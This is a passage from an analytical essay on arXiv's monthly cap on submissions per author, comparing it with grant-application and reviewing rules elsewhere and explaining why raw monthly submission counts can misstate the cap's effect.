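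The US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, adopted a rule closer to a limit per author. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six applications per calendar year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. An application with several leaders counts against each of them. The agency had found one investigator who submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. A laboratory can still name a different leader, but that person becomes responsible for the grant, whereas uploading a colleague's preprint takes a few minutes.

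A limit on applications can also harm an honest scientist more than a limit on preprints. She can post a third preprint next month, but may have nowhere else to send a seventh grant application. If each application had a 10% chance of success, she would have a 47% chance of winning at least one grant with six applications and a 72% chance with twelve.

ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for conferences on language processing. It requires all authors to register as reviewers or as the senior reviewers who supervise them, and rejects papers whose authors don't, according to its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025). Reviewers who don't do their work can lose access to the reviews of their own papers. The registration requirement brings in more reviewers when more people submit papers, but not when the same people submit more papers.

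Publishers have mostly relied on authors to disclose their use of AI, although He and Bu found that hardly any do. arXiv also requires authors to report significant use of generative AI, but a cap or an endorsement requirement doesn't depend on their honesty. In 2025, publishers including Frontiers and PLOS tightened their rules for papers that draw only on open health data. These rules apply whether or not AI helped to write the paper, and they burden careful researchers who use the same data sets.

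### Objections to the cap

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, makes the fullest case against arXiv's cap. She argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should act against them instead of limiting everyone. The cap also restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student who wants to post her thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. Because rejected papers count toward the cap, authors may hold back unusual work that a volunteer moderator might reject.

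Some of these burdens are small. The laboratory can ask a second co-author to submit the third paper. A student who is the sole author of six chapters would need three months to post them all. The objection about rejected papers is stronger, especially for people whose work doesn't fit neatly into one subject. arXiv's defence is that the flood of submissions was already delaying honest authors.

Avasthi objects more broadly that arXiv now limits the pace of sharing to what its volunteers can read. Scientists who use AI well may get from a question to a result in days, and she thinks small or unfinished results are exactly what preprint servers should carry. She would have software check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the deposited data, and would give faster treatment to papers that link their claims to data, code and records of how the work was done. This would make papers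 easier to verify instead of limiting how many are produced. But Sigurðsson says arXiv has plenty of possible tools. The work is in testing and deploying them, and they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

Richardson points out that arXiv's mission is to share papers quickly, not to check their quality. But in some fields, having a complete paper on arXiv has become an achievement in itself, which gives people a reason to post weak ones. Stricter entry rules could make having a paper there even more valuable.

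### What a monthly count can show

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap and a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Prolific authors said that their output could be explained. One person may, for example, handle the submissions for a whole group.

October's total was 4% higher than September's. Submissions had been growing by nearly 4% a month since September 2025, when arXiv received about 26,000, so October's total looks like what would have happened without a cap. But October may usually be a busier month, and it was a record month in 2024 too (Price, 2024). If October normally brings 10% more papers than September, arXiv should have expected about 44,400, and the cap may have prevented about 2,200.

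Total submissions are also a poor measure of the effect of a rule aimed at a few people. If 500 people had each been submitting six papers a month, the cap would remove 2,000 papers, or 5% of September's total, and ordinary growth would hide most of that drop. If each of them found two colleagues to share the uploading, the cap would remove none.

The way papers are dated can create a false trend in monthly counts. The mathematician Peter Woit noticed that arXiv's high-energy theory section seemed to have grown from 780 papers in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025. Chang (2026) confirmed the figures, then saw that the search had dated papers by their most recent version and ran it again with the original dates. If authors post 1,000 papers every month and revise 300 of them three months later, a count by latest version still shows 1,000 for older months, because each loses 300 papers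 and gains 300 revised ones. The latest three months show 1,300, an apparent 30% rise, because they have gained 300 revised papers but have not yet lost any.

Many of the people who submitted most in September were probably having an unusually busy month and would have submitted less in October anyway, so following them would not isolate the cap's effect. Renault and colleagues found the same kind of error in the estimates of LLM users' output. It would be better to choose heavy submitters by their record in early 2026 and compare their submissions after the cap with those of similar people on a server without one. arXiv could also publish the number of papers per submitter, moderators' hours and how long papers wait. The last two matter most for judging the cap, since arXiv introduced it to save moderators' time, which could fall even while total submissions keep rising.
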